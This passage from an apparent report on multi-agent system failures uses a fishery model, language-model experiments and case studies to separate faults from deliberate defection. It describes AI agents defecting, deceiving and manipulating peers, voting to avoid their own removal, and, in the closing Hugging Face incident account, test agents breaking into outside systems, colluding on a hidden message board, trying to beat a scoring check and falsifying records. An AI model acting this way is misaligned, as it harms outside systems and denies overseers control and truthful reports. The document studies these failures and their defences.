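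Obvious errors sometimes did less harm than subtle ones, as with the false readings of 100 and 11.5. In three systems, performance rose when the share of wrong lines in a message went from 40 to 60 percent, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. Code that broke the rules of the programming language did less damage than code that ran but did the wrong thing. In a few cases, a team did better with injected errors than without them. In one of these, the program already contained an unnoticed mistake. A second agent noticed the injected error nearby and asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed both.

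Huang and colleagues also tested two defences. The "Challenger" instructs every agent to question the work it receives, and the "Inspector" is an extra agent that checks and corrects all messages. A programming team with a linear structure solved 76.2 percent of its problems without faults, but only 43.3 percent after the coder's instructions were rewritten to make it faulty. Using both defences raised this to 75.0 percent, recovering 96.4 percent of the loss. The tests did not include a faulty Inspector, which could do more harm than a faulty coder because it can rewrite every message.

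### Faults in the instructions

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected a wider range of faults into more recent models, GPT-5 (August 2025) and DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024). Its 15 fault types include unworkable plans, lost memories, invented facts, malformed tool commands, confused roles and messages that loop. It injected faults by changing the instructions, rewriting an agent's output or rerouting its messages.

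The experiments covered three systems. MetaGPT writes programs in a sequence of steps. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and uses a judge to send flawed answers back for revision. Camel pairs two agents, which were given online shopping tasks. The robustness score considers only the tasks a system solves without a fault, and is the share of them it still solves with the fault.

| Injected fault | System | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
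| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unworkable plan | MetaGPT | 56% | 44% |
| Invented facts | MetaGPT | 45% | 23% |
| Confused roles | Table-Critic | 79% | 91% |
| Blind trust | Table-Critic | 6% | 71% |

GPT-5 outperformed DeepSeek-V3 on all three systems when no faults were introduced, and it coped better with bad plans and invented facts. It did worse when the fault was in the agents' own instructions. For the blind-trust fault, Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to accept the other agent's answers without checking and then put errors into those answers. GPT-5 mostly followed this instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often checked anyway and so still solved about 55 percent of all the questions, compared with about 5 percent for GPT-5. These results support having some checks that an agent's instructions cannot switch off, rather than choosing a less obedient model, which may also ignore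 sound instructions.

Such checks worked well where the fault had a recognisable form. MetaGPT's software filters out duplicate and misdirected messages. The system kept more than 93 percent of its successes under all the message-routing faults, but lost all of them under the blind-trust fault.

The design of the system mattered too. When given unworkable plans, Table-Critic kept more than 89 percent of its successes with either model, while MetaGPT kept 56 and 44 percent. Jia and colleagues credit Table-Critic's loop of criticism and revision. But each system ran on a different set of tasks, which may explain some of the difference. A flawed plan may be easier to repair when the task is to read a table than when it is to write a program.

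Two of the 15 faults are vague and contradictory requests from the user. Jia and colleagues list them as faults between agents, but the user is outside the team, so they are external disturbances by the definitions used here. They were among the most damaging faults. MetaGPT kept at most 14 percent of its successes, and even Table-Critic kept only 17 to 41 percent. Table-Critic's judge can compare an answer with the request, but that doesn't help when the request is wrong and every agent has received the same one. The remedy is to ask the user what they meant. In some runs the agents noticed the contradiction, but the system gave them no way to ask.

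## Agents that defect or manipulate others

A fisher who overfishes for profit has a reason to carry on, and his neighbours have a reason to join him. The faulty agents in the previous section gained nothing from their faults. A boat with a sonar stuck at 100 tons lands no extra fish because of it, so other fishers have no reason to want the same fault.

### What a defector gains

Suppose two months of the season remain and the lake is full. This month, each of the five fishers takes either 10 or 20 tons. The remaining stock then doubles, to a maximum of 100 tons, and next month the fishers divide all of it equally. The table shows one fisher's total catch over the two months.

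| Other fishers who take 20 tons | He takes 10 tons | He takes 20 tons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | 36 |
| One | 26 | 32 |
| Two | 22 | 28 |
| Three | 18 | 24 |
| Four | 14 | 20 |

Taking 20 tons instead of 10 earns him 6 tons more in every row, because the extra 10 tons would have grown to only 20 by next month, and his share of those would be 4. If all five reason this way, each ends up with 20 tons instead of 30.

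Fishers are tempted to defect before anyone does, but the first defector makes the temptation visible by earning 36 tons while his neighbours earn 26. Suppose every season ends with the same two months on a full lake, and each time one more fisher copies the highest earner. The first to switch raises his total from 26 to 32 tons, and the last raises his from 14 to 20. Each switch raises that fisher's total by 6 tons and lowers each of the others' by 4. Once two neighbours have copied the original defector, he earns 28 tons, less than when everyone held back. Even fishers who don't envy him may stop cooperating, because they held back only on condition that everyone did.

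Suppose instead that one boat's torn net kills 10 tons of fish that nobody lands. The lake loses as much as it lost to the first defector, but each of the five fishers, including the one with the torn net, ends up with 26 tons. The fishers have no incentive to tear their own nets, so the damage does not spread.

Some failures look profitable. A fisher who lands 20 tons because his scale has jammed earns 36 tons, the same as the defector, and neighbours who see only the catch figures may copy him. He can remove their reason to copy him by giving the surplus away.

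*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language-model agents in four games with this kind of conflict, telling each agent to maximise its own points. In single rounds, the newer models almost always defected. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, in all but one game. The agents' average payoff was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. *CoopEval* then simulated copying by letting the more successful models become more common, which drove out GPT-4o and lowered the average to 0.02.

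### One greedy agent among language models

In the GovSim fishery simulation, Piatti and colleagues added a profit-seeking newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents after three months. The resource lasted twelve months in 33 percent of these runs, compared with 53 percent of runs without the newcomer. The average agent's total catch was 35 units, down from 66. The newcomer accounts for only part of the failures, since almost half of the groups without it also ruined their resource.

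Kulshreshtha and colleagues used GovSim to test a wider range of uncooperative behaviour. Besides greed, deception and threats, their taxonomy contains:

- **Punishment:** an agent harms those who break rules or compete with it, even at its own expense.
- **First-mover advantage:** an agent takes so much early on that the others have to accept what is left.
- **Panic buying:** an agent overuses the resource because it fears that the others will do so first. The fear alone can cause the shortage.

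An agent given a single instruction to misbehave may drift from it when the other agents respond, so the simulation runs in four stages. A generator drafts five plans, each with a catch and a message for every round. A verifier rejects plans that break the environment's rules or don't match the intended behaviour. A scorer picks the best remaining plan based on how closely it follows the behaviour, how profitable and persuasive it is, and how hard it is to detect. After each round, a refiner adjusts the rest of the plan in response to what the other agents have said and done.

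With the generator alone, a composite score for the group's health fell to 51 percent of its normal value, and with all four stages it fell to 16 percent. Human raters recognised the intended behaviour in 29 of 30 runs. (The text gives panic buying as the behaviour they missed once, but the table of ratings gives deception.)

Each group had four agents, one of them uncooperative in the disturbed runs. The table averages over all six behaviours. Overuse is the share of catches above the sustainable limit.

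| Model | Rounds survived, cooperative group | Rounds survived, one uncooperative agent | Overuse, cooperative group | Overuse, one uncooperative agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 0% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 8% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 34% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 43% | 80% |

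Cooperative agents were perfectly stable only with the two GPT models, although the paper's abstract reports this for cooperative agents in general. Mistral 7B groups collapsed after one round with or without an uncooperative agent, so their survival times can't be used to measure the effect of defection. The Mistral Large result could be due to chance, given how much its runs varied.

In the fishing runs with GPT-4.1-mini, greed and first-mover advantage destroyed the resource fastest. Groups with a deceiver lasted longer, and groups with a punisher lasted longest, because the punisher acts only after someone breaks its rule.

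These results don't show whether the other agents copied the defector. In one sample plan, the greedy agent takes 25 tons a round. Even if the other three keep landing 10 tons each, as the cooperative GPT agents did on average, the lake empties in the fourth round. The defector gets at most 100 tons, compared with 120 for cooperating through all twelve rounds, so a greedy agent can catch more than a cooperative one over two months but less over a year. The greedy groups reportedly collapsed even sooner, so either the greedy agent took more than 25 tons a round or the others raised their catches too. The experiments also had no agent that overfished by accident, so they don't show how much of the damage depends on intent.

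### Changing what others see

In terms of the Markov game, a manipulator alters what the others observe so that their usual policies produce the actions he wants. The lake's rules and the policies themselves stay the same. He can do this with a message, such as a false report that the fish are diseased, or with an action, such as anchoring for hours over an empty part of the lake so that the others follow him there. The action misleads the others even though they see the boat's true position, so there is no false report for anyone to refute.

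An agent can gain more by lying than by ordinary defection. If the other four stay ashore this month and the liar takes 20 tons, the remaining 80 grow back to 100. Over the two months he gets 40 tons, more than any figure in the payoff table, and the others get 20 each. Because the lake is full again, a harbour master who monitored only the stock would not notice the deception.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed that actions alone can manipulate learned policies. They froze existing policies for simulated two-robot games and trained new opponents to beat these victims. Because the victim's policy is frozen, it becomes part of the transition rule, like the partner's policy in the formula for T, and the attacker faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The attackers needed less than 3 percent as many training steps as the victims.

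In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47 percent of games. An adversarial blocker won 86 percent without ever standing up, because its posture on the ground caused the runner to make mistakes. When the blocker's position was hidden from the runner, the runner won 99 percent of its games against the adversarial blocker, so the attack had worked through what the runner saw. However, with the position hidden, the runner lost 78 percent of its games to a normal blocker, so ignoring other agents protects against this attack but weakens play against normal opponents.

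Gleave and colleagues also tested a lifeless opponent and one that moved at random. Each won less than 1 percent of games against the runner, so the runner could handle a failed opponent but not a manipulative one. The contrast was weaker in a penalty shoot-out, where these opponents won up to half of the games. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) found that deliberately chosen direct changes to a policy's observations were about ten times as effective as random noise.

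### Defences against the last attack

Gleave and colleagues defended the victim by training it against its attacker. This stopped that attacker, but they could then train another one, which won by physically getting in the victim's way.

Adversarial opponents can exploit even highly skilled agents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the attackers exploited blind spots in programs that play the board game Go far better than any human. They beat these programs without playing well themselves.

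Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences for such programs:

- **Training on examples of the known attack.** The defended program never lost to the original attacker. But further training, at 8 percent of the computing cost of the defence, brought that attacker's win rate back up to 92 percent.
- **Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence.** The final program usually beat the earlier attackers, but a new one won 81 percent of games after training with less than 5 percent of the program's computing power.
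- **A different type of neural network.** The known type of attack still worked.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on one pattern that amateur players quickly learn to counter. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the agents are vulnerable because they train against copies of themselves, which rarely produces such situations.

Two newer approaches vary the opponents or partners used in training. *PoolFlip* (2025) reports that defenders in a simulated computer-security game typically fail against opponents other than the one they trained against, so it trains them against a growing pool of opponents. In cooperative tasks, an adversary trained to make its partner fail can sabotage its own part of the job, which teaches the partner little. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a training method that prevents this self-sabotage and reports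 better results with unfamiliar partners.

Defences against disturbances in the environment may not protect against manipulation by other agents. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning in Multi-party* (2025) found that a defence meant for manipulated environments had no effect on attacks through another agent's behaviour. A defence based on retraining worked only when there was one attacker and one victim with directly opposed interests, and the defender already knew the attacking agent.

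### Messages that mislead

Language-model agents manipulate others mostly through text. Checking helps against false statements of fact. For example, an agent told that the fish are diseased can catch one and look. But agents can't check a promise to take only 10 tons next month until the catch figures come out. Checking may not help against a threat at all, because the threat may be true.

An independent supervisor can instead look for signs of malicious intent. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* gave language models the conversations and decisions of a real human-AI team over 25 rounds. The models could identify malicious behaviour as it happened, without task-specific information. A team that relied on such a supervisor would still have to decide how to handle false accusations.

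The way accurate information is presented can sway a group's decision. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) extended GovSim so that agents write laws as short programs and vote on them after seeing a preview of their effects. In one test, agents voted on versions of a law that removes a member. Approval was 8 percent when the preview named the agent who would be removed immediately, and 55 percent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis and the preview showed no effects.

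Giving voters the full text of the law did not close the gap. Most of them described the removal in their own words, so they had apparently understood the law and still judged it differently. An agent that controlled the timing of a law or the wording of its summary could exploit the same weakness, although here Rehm chose the versions, so no agent was manipulating another.

### Sanctions and an honest fisher's bad season

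Defection responds to incentives, so a sanction can stop it by removing the gain. In the payoff table, an agent gains 6 tons by overfishing, so a fine of more than 6 tons is enough if the harbour master catches every offender. If he catches only half of them, the fine has to exceed 12 tons.

An honest agent may be sanctioned if nobody can see the catches. In the two-fisher lake example, the first fisher always fishes moderately and sees only whether a high stock stays high. Suppose he sanctions his partner if the stock falls in three or more of ten months that start with a high stock.

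| Partner | Lake | Chance of a fall each month | Chance of a sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always fishes heavily | Normal | 50% | 95% |
| Always fishes moderately | Normal | 10% | 7% |
| Always fishes moderately | Drought | 28.4% | 57% |

Waiting ten months usually keeps the fisher from punishing an honest partner for ordinary bad luck, but not for a drought. A harsher penalty would only make that mistake more harmful. The fisher needs a record of his partner's catches.

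Sanctions also differ in whether they deplete the shared resource. The sample punisher in Kulshreshtha and colleagues' work cooperates until someone takes more than 8 tons, then takes 40 tons every round from then on. With four agents on a full lake, each can sustainably take 12.5 tons, so a harmless catch of 10 tons triggers the punishment. If the other three agents keep catching 10 tons each, the punisher then empties a full lake in two rounds. A fine would transfer fish from one owner to another without depleting the lake.

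Reputation lets the whole group share the task of punishing defectors. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, agents met new partners each round and could see those partners' recent actions. Agents defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, so an honest fisher could lose his next partner's cooperation after one bad month. A good record didn't help much, because agents cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

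A simple record also does not distinguish a cheat from an agent that defected to punish one. Adding the history of each partner's partners solves this in theory, but it lowered the group's score from 0.32 to 0.23, possibly because the models handled the longer histories badly.

### Making cooperation pay

Changing the rewards can remove the dilemma. Suppose the five fishers agree that anyone who takes 20 tons must give 2 tons to each of the others. An overfisher still gains 6 tons but now gives away 8, so holding back is better by 2 tons whatever the others do. These transfers only redistribute the catch, and nobody owes anything if everyone holds back.

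Tewolde and colleagues compared such contracts with other arrangements, using the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | What it adds | Average score | After copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | Partners meet again | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (simple record) | New partners see past actions | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Mediation | A third party acts for those who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
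| Contracts | Players agree on payments tied to actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With the contracts in place, copying spread cooperation instead of defection, because cooperating had become more profitable. This result depends on enforcement. The games applied the contracts automatically, but on a real lake a fisher could avoid paying by under-reporting his catch. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that everyone defecting and rejecting the contract remains a stable outcome. Payments also can't fix mechanical faults, such as a jammed winch. If agents are still in training, designers can instead change the rewards they learn from.

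### Removing a member

Exclusion also works on agents that ignore fines, but the group has to identify the right agent and be willing to remove it. In Rehm's fishery, 17 percent of proposed laws openly named a member for removal, and voters passed only 1.6 percent of those. Agents also voted to protect themselves. When a preview showed whom a law would remove, one model voted for its own proposal 85 percent of the time if it would remove a peer, but only 3 percent of the time if it would remove the model itself.

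Removing members is a poor remedy for an external disturbance. In Rehm's harshest setting, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 tons a month, while five agents need 35. Groups that made laws by majority vote got through twelve rounds without starvation in 2.5 percent of runs. When a single agent could enact laws alone, every proposed removal passed, but the success rate rose only to 15 percent, an increase that may be due to chance. A shared reserve of 100 tons raised the success rate to 27.5 percent, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members.

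### A defector who looks normal

Each of these remedies depends on someone noticing the defector first. Trimmed averaging, which discards the most extreme reports, does little against a defector who stays within the plausible range. Suppose the four honest fishers land 8, 9, 11 and 12 tons each month, in random order, and the defector always lands 12. His catch matches an honest fisher's every month. Even if the harbour master discarded one of the two highest figures, that would not restore the fish already caught.

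Together the five take 52 tons a month instead of 50. A full lake falls to 96 tons the next month, then to 88, 72 and 40, and the fifth month's catch empties it.

Running totals expose the defector because honest fishers' good and bad months tend to cancel out. After four months he has landed 48 tons, and there is only a 1 in 64 chance that an honest fisher has landed as much. But by then only 40 tons of fish remain. If the group acts after two months, the lake still holds 88 tons, but there is a 1 in 4 chance that one of the honest fishers has the same total as the defector.

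## How one kind sets off the other, and how the cause is found

A drought can lead honest fishers to overfish. Suppose fish sell for $1,000 a ton, and the harbour master fines each fisher $1,000 for every ton he catches above his share of the safe catch. On a full lake, catching an extra ton leaves a fisher 0.6 tons better off after subtracting his share of the lost growth. That gain is worth $600, which is less than the fine, so he leaves the ton in the water.

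Then the familiar drought cuts the stock to 60 tons and the safe catch to 6 tons each, and the shortage doubles the price. An extra ton now gains him $1,200, more than the fine. If all five fishers take 8 tons each instead of 6, the lake holds only 40 tons next month, and if they do it again, they empty it.

The drought is the trigger, the event that starts the damage. The overfishing is an amplifier, a process that makes the damage larger than the trigger alone would. The harbour master can't prevent a drought, but he can reduce the overfishing by tying the fine to the price of fish. A fine of $2,000 a ton would again exceed the gain.

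Scarcity doesn't always have this effect. If shops can buy fish from other lakes, the price hardly changes, and fishers who see the stock falling may agree to catch less.

A very small disturbance can set off a strong amplifier. Suppose there is no drought, but a false rumour of one doubles the price and each fisher takes 12 tons a month instead of 10. The fishers empty the full lake in the third month, although the rumour itself killed no fish. Kovalenko and Sornette (2012), in *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*, reject the idea that big crises need big shocks. They distinguish a stressor, a demand placed on a system, from stress, the system's internal reaction to it. They also suggest drawing crisis scenarios as electronic circuits. One component, modelled on a transistor, represents a case where the failure of A brings down C only if B is switched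 on. In the lake example, A is the drought, C is the fish stock, and B is a fine too small to deter anyone.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4 percent from their previous close, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) produced the report with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now).

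Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m., a large trader started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index), according to the report, as quoted in Mother Jones (2010). The magazine identifies the trader as Waddell & Reed Financial, a Kansas firm. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

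Under such a rule, the program's own sales can lead it to sell more. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If nervous traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 60,000, the program sells 5,400, even though no new buyers have arrived. The regulators concluded that heavy trading is not a reliable sign of liquidity, the supply of people willing to trade near the current price. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* reports their findings that selling pressure led important participants to withdraw, liquidity disappeared, and some securities traded at absurd prices.

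The sale triggered the crash, and the volume rule and the withdrawals amplified it. The program followed its instructions, and a trader who stops buying in a falling market may be acting sensibly, so the crash did not require any part of the system to malfunction. The ferry and lander accidents were similar in this respect.

In *The Telltale Trade*, Daly recalls that most people at the time blamed high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell at very high speed, and calls the regulators' finding the complete opposite. The two explanations are easier to reconcile than that suggests. The regulators rejected high-frequency traders as the trigger, but they warned that selling programs and trading algorithms can quickly erode liquidity when they interact. They also said that a large automated sale can set off extreme price movements when the market is under stress, especially if the program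 ignores prices.

The regulators published their final findings on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They had detailed records, but they couldn't rerun the afternoon without the sale, or with the sale and calmer traders. How much the sale and the traders' behaviour each contributed is therefore still a matter of judgement. Whether the trigger was internal also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, because the seller was part of the market but not one of the high-frequency traders.

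### The shape of a peak

The way a disturbance develops over time may give a clue to its origin, even without records of individual actions. Sornette, Deschâtres and colleagues, in *Endogenous Versus Exogenous Shocks in Complex Networks*, looked for such clues in book sales. A peak in sales is exogenous if it comes from outside the network of buyers, for example from a newspaper article, and endogenous if it grows inside the network as readers recommend a book to one another.

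The sales of two books in 2002 illustrate the difference. On 4 June, the *New York Times* praised the research of Miriam Nelson, the author of *Strong Women Stay Young*. The next day, her book jumped from a rank in the 2,000s on Amazon to sixth in less than 12 hours. Nora Roberts's *Heaven and Earth* peaked at the end of the same month without any such article. Over about four months, its sales rose slowly and then fell almost symmetrically.

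Sornette and colleagues model the rate of sales at time t as

λ(t) = S(t) + sum over earlier buyers i of μᵢ × φ(t − tᵢ).

S(t) covers sales that no earlier buyer prompted, including those due to news and advertising. Buyer i, who bought at time tᵢ, influences μᵢ potential buyers, and φ describes how long they take to react. The model assumes that φ fades slowly, in proportion to 1/t^(1+θ), where θ is a number between 0 and 1. It also assumes that each buyer prompts, on average, almost one further purchase. For a peak at time t_c, it then predicts two laws:

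- After an external shock, sales fall in proportion to 1/(t − t_c)^(1−θ), with no build-up beforehand.
- Around an internal peak, sales rise and fall in proportion to 1/|t − t_c|^(1−2θ).

Sales fall more slowly after an internal peak because the recommendations have been spreading for longer and have reached more people, some of whom haven't bought the book yet. With θ at 0.3, the exponents are 0.7 and 0.4. The table shows the resulting daily sales as a share of sales one day after the peak. Its last column gives the model's prediction for a book that sells through publicity, with hardly any recommendation chains.

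| Days after the peak | External shock (0.7) | Internal peak (0.4) | Hardly any recommendations (1.3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| 100 | 4% | 16% | 0.3% |

To test this, the researchers estimated sales from Amazon ranks recorded every six hours. They found about 1,000 peaks and kept the 138 whose decline closely followed a power law, the type of curve the model predicts. The measured exponents formed two clusters, with medians of about 0.75 and 0.45.

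In a separate check based on the build-up, peaks that followed a steeper four-day rise tended to decline faster, as the model predicts. When the researchers kept only the clearest cases, in which sales had risen either more than 30-fold or less than 2-fold in those four days, 30 peaks remained. A single value of θ, about 0.3, fitted the decline after the external shocks and both sides of the internal peaks.

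Both measured exponents are far below 1.3, so word-of-mouth recommendations accounted for most of the sales even after an external shock such as a newspaper article. In the model, one sale leads to n/(1 − n) further sales, where n is the average number of sales each buyer prompts directly. This comes to 1 further sale if n is 0.5, 9 if it is 0.9 and 99 if it is 0.99. A small change in how readily people copy one another can therefore matter more than the size of the original shock.

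The test provides little evidence about the 860 or so peaks that the researchers left out. Many of these had complicated aftermaths, probably because several outside influences overlapped. Sornette and colleagues call the distinction "in general murky" and recommend judging it by probabilities over many cases.

The result also depends heavily on how influence fades. According to *The Dynamics of Book Sales*, if influence fades exponentially, losing the same share of its strength every day, the shape of the decline no longer distinguishes internal peaks from external ones. If influence fades faster than exponentially, internal peaks decline faster than external ones, the reverse of the original prediction. Lambiotte and Ausloos, in *Endo- vs. Exo-genous shocks and relaxation rates in book and music "sales"*, studied 111 shocks and found this reversed order, with internal peaks declining about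 twice as fast. They also found that an exponential decline towards a new level fitted about as well as a power law. Their comparison concerns the short-term decline, so it doesn't flatly contradict results based on longer periods. Even so, an analyst can't infer an external cause from a fast decline without first establishing how influence fades in that system.

The build-up is probably the safer clue, because in this model an internal peak has one however influence fades. But it separates gradual causes from sudden ones, which is not quite the same as separating internal from external. An external cause such as a drought can worsen over months, and an internal fault such as a jammed scale can change a fisher's catch overnight.

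When a crisis builds up gradually, there may be time to act. Kovalenko and Sornette list warning signs that include larger swings and slower recovery from small upsets. If the lake used to recover from a poor month within a month and now takes three, the fishers should cut their catch before looking for the cause.

### Logs and replays

To find a cause in a group of agents, investigators usually start with a log of each agent's actions. The fisher who saw only the stock could not tell a greedy partner from a drought, but the harbour master, who had a record of every catch, could. A log records what happened, but an event is a cause only if the outcome would have been different without it. To test that, an investigator can replay the run from a saved state and change one thing, either by replacing an agent or by removing the environmental shock.

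After the drought, five fishers each took 8 tons a month from the lake and emptied it in the second month. The table shows the results replays would give, assuming a restrained fisher takes a tenth of the stock.

| Replay | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing changed | Lake empty in the second month |
| One fisher replaced by a restrained one | Lake empty in the third month |
| All five replaced by restrained ones | Stock stays at 60 tons |
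| Drought removed, so the price stays normal | Stock stays at 100 tons |

Replacing any one fisher only delays the collapse by a month, so an investigator who tested them one at a time might clear all five and blame the drought. But replacing all five also saves the lake. The tons saved by each change can't be added up to divide the blame into percentages, because removing the drought saves 100 tons and removing the overfishing saves 60, while the lake never held more than 100.

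Agents that choose partly at random may produce a different outcome in a replay even when nothing has changed, so each version needs many runs. Replacing an agent with a more restrained one may also lead the others to take more, in which case the replay measures the combined effect of the replacement and their response.

### Can a language model find the culprit?

Logs from teams of language models can be too long for people to read, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the cause of a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the run to fail. Step accuracy is how often a method picks that step, and agent accuracy is how often it picks any step by the same agent. If a coding agent writes at steps 3, 7 and 12 and makes the fatal error at step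 7, a method that picks step 12 has the right agent but the wrong step.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for finding the cause of a failure, and compared three ways for a language model to search the log: reading it all at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly halving it and keeping the half the model judges to contain the error. *DeFA* (2026) repeated the step-by-step method on the benchmark's 184 failed runs. The ranges below cover the test conditions in each paper.

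| Source | How the model reads the log | Right agent | Exact step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* | All at once | 51–55% | 4–14% |
| *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* | By halves | 30–52% | 7–24% |
| *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* | Step by step | 26–35% | 7–26% |
| *DeFA* | Step by step | 41–47% | 22–27% |

Reading the whole log at once works best for naming the agent at fault, since the evidence may be spread throughout it. Reading step by step was generally better for locating the error, because language models struggle to retrieve details from a long text. The 2026 figures are higher than the earlier step-by-step ones, but *DeFA* pools runs from hand-built and automatically generated systems, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The 2026 method still named the wrong agent more than half the time, which makes it too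 unreliable for deciding which agent to remove.

A prediction a few steps away from the error can still help a person who then reads that part of the log. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) therefore also counts a prediction as correct if it falls within a set number of steps of the error. With a tolerance of three steps, accuracy in *DeFA* rises to about 60 percent.

Benchmarks can make finding the cause easier than it is in practice. An investigator who knows the right answer to the problem can look for the point where the team departed from it, but a team in real use usually works on problems that nobody has solved yet. *BLADE* (2026) withholds the reference answer for this reason, and removes labels that would reveal where researchers had planted an error.

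A deeper difficulty is that the task is defined as finding one decisive error by one agent. That definition fits the jammed scale, but not the five fishers after the drought or a team whose user gave it contradictory instructions. In those cases, the correct answer might be every agent or none. Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark that *DeFA* also uses, partly addresses this by allowing more than one acceptable answer for some runs.

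### An attack seen from both sides

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous system of AI agents that had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model had powered the agents. It closed the weaknesses they had used, replaced the affected credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

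The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking skills and had not intended them to reach the internet. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion the next day and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had correctly treated the intrusion as an outside attack, but for OpenAI it was misbehaviour by its own test agents.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack.

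The trigger was partly a fault in the test. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken in the way the task demands, and METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Figures in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) support this. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

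The message board amplified the attack by letting agents share discoveries, divide up the work and take on one another's goals. Participation rose from about 20 percent of the agents on the board to more than 90 percent after one of them found a way to read Hugging Face's files. One agent had decided that it should not harm outside systems, but carried on when another posted "GO". Others refused to take part.

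The agents also wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to get past this check. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, so the attack gained them nothing.

| Boundary drawn around | The impossible tasks | The attack |
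| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Outside, and unknown to it | External disturbance |
| OpenAI | A fault inside the company | Internal disturbance |
| The group of test agents | External disturbance | Internal disturbance |

The available remedies depend on where the boundary is drawn. Hugging Face could strengthen its defences but couldn't repair the test or retrain the agents. OpenAI could do both, and says it now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

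Earlier that month, the problem had returned after a remedy that left the trigger in place. Agents had already been using a message board in June, and their traffic overloaded a shared software service until it failed on 4 July. For anyone else who relied on that service, the agents' misbehaviour was now a change in the environment. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew of and rebuilt the service, which also erased the board. It then resumed the tests, including the impossible tasks, and by 8 July the agents had a new board. The managers in charge of the response had not understood how much the agents were communicating, according to OpenAI, so they had dealt with the damage to the service without dealing with the agents that caused it.

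METR worked from unusually rich logs, about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but it found that the agents had falsified records of actions in roughly 7 percent of them. All the falsifications it found were small tests, though it can't rule out subtler ones. There was far too much text for people to read in six days, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent they were examining.

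It is less certain why the agents were disposed to behave this way. OpenAI reports that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training reinforced the cheating. METR's investigation did not cover training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future independent investigators to examine questions such as whether particular training runs produced the behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures address the cause.

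Replaying the tasks under different conditions could test some of these explanations. OpenAI tested how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same hacking tasks, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and software setup. This suggests that the agents' surroundings mattered a great deal, but the comparison changes several things at once and doesn't show what would have happened without the impossible tasks or the board. METR could not run such tests on the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

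## Measuring both kinds in the same shared-resource game

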